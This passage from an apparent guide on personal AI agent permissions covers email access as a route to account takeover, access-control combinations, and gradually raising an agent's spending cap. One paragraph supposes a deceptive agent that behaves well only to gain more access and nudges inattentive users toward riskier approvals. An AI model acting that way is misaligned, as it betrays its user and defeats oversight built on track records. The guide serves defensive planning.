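The assistant never needed permission to send email or make payments. Many services use email to confirm who someone is, so being able to read a mailbox can amount to controlling the accounts registered to it.

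Testing every combination of apps is impractical. Ten connected apps make 45 pairs, and the 4,000 apps available to dots make about eight million, not counting groups of three. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a history of each session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions, though someone has to think of each combination first. For example, it could block password pages for the rest of any session in which the agent has read email.

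This objection is serious, and it changes how a user should apply the ladder. Before adding a permission, the user should ask what an attacker could do with everything the agent would then have, and choose the step based on the worst possibility. The writer can also break up the most dangerous combination of permissions by having important accounts send password reset links to a second address that the assistant can't read, or require a code from the writer's phone. The assistant can also work without a browser in any job that involves reading strangers' email.

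### From small stakes to large ones

Good conduct at low stakes may be weak evidence of good conduct at high stakes. An assistant whose record is 300 payments of $5 has never handled a rental deposit. No published study appears to measure how well an agent's behaviour in small tasks predicts its behaviour in large ones, so raising the cap under the promotion rule relies on an untested assumption.

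The assumption is more plausible for some failures than for others. Paying a $50 bill involves the same kind of document and the same tool call as paying a $5 bill, so an assistant that reads one amount correctly will probably read the other correctly. But large payments are often more complicated, with deposits, instalments and conditions. They are also more attractive to thieves, who have little reason to attack an agent that can spend only $5.

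Deliberate misbehaviour would be the worst case. Feng and colleagues ask how developers could detect an agent whose aims conflict with its user's and which gradually persuades an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. An agent that behaved well only to gain more access would have a perfect record until it got that access, so even a long clean record could not rule out this behaviour. None of the evidence about personal agents shows that they do this.

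The user can keep new tasks close to past ones by raising the spending cap gradually. Raising it from $50 to $75 requires less extrapolation than raising it to $500. The assistant can also prepare large payments for the user to make personally, which produces evidence about how it handles them without giving it control of the money. To guard against an attacker or a deceptive agent, the user has to rely on the card issuer's limit, and should set the monthly ceiling at an amount they could afford to lose even if the assistant's record turned out to be worthless.
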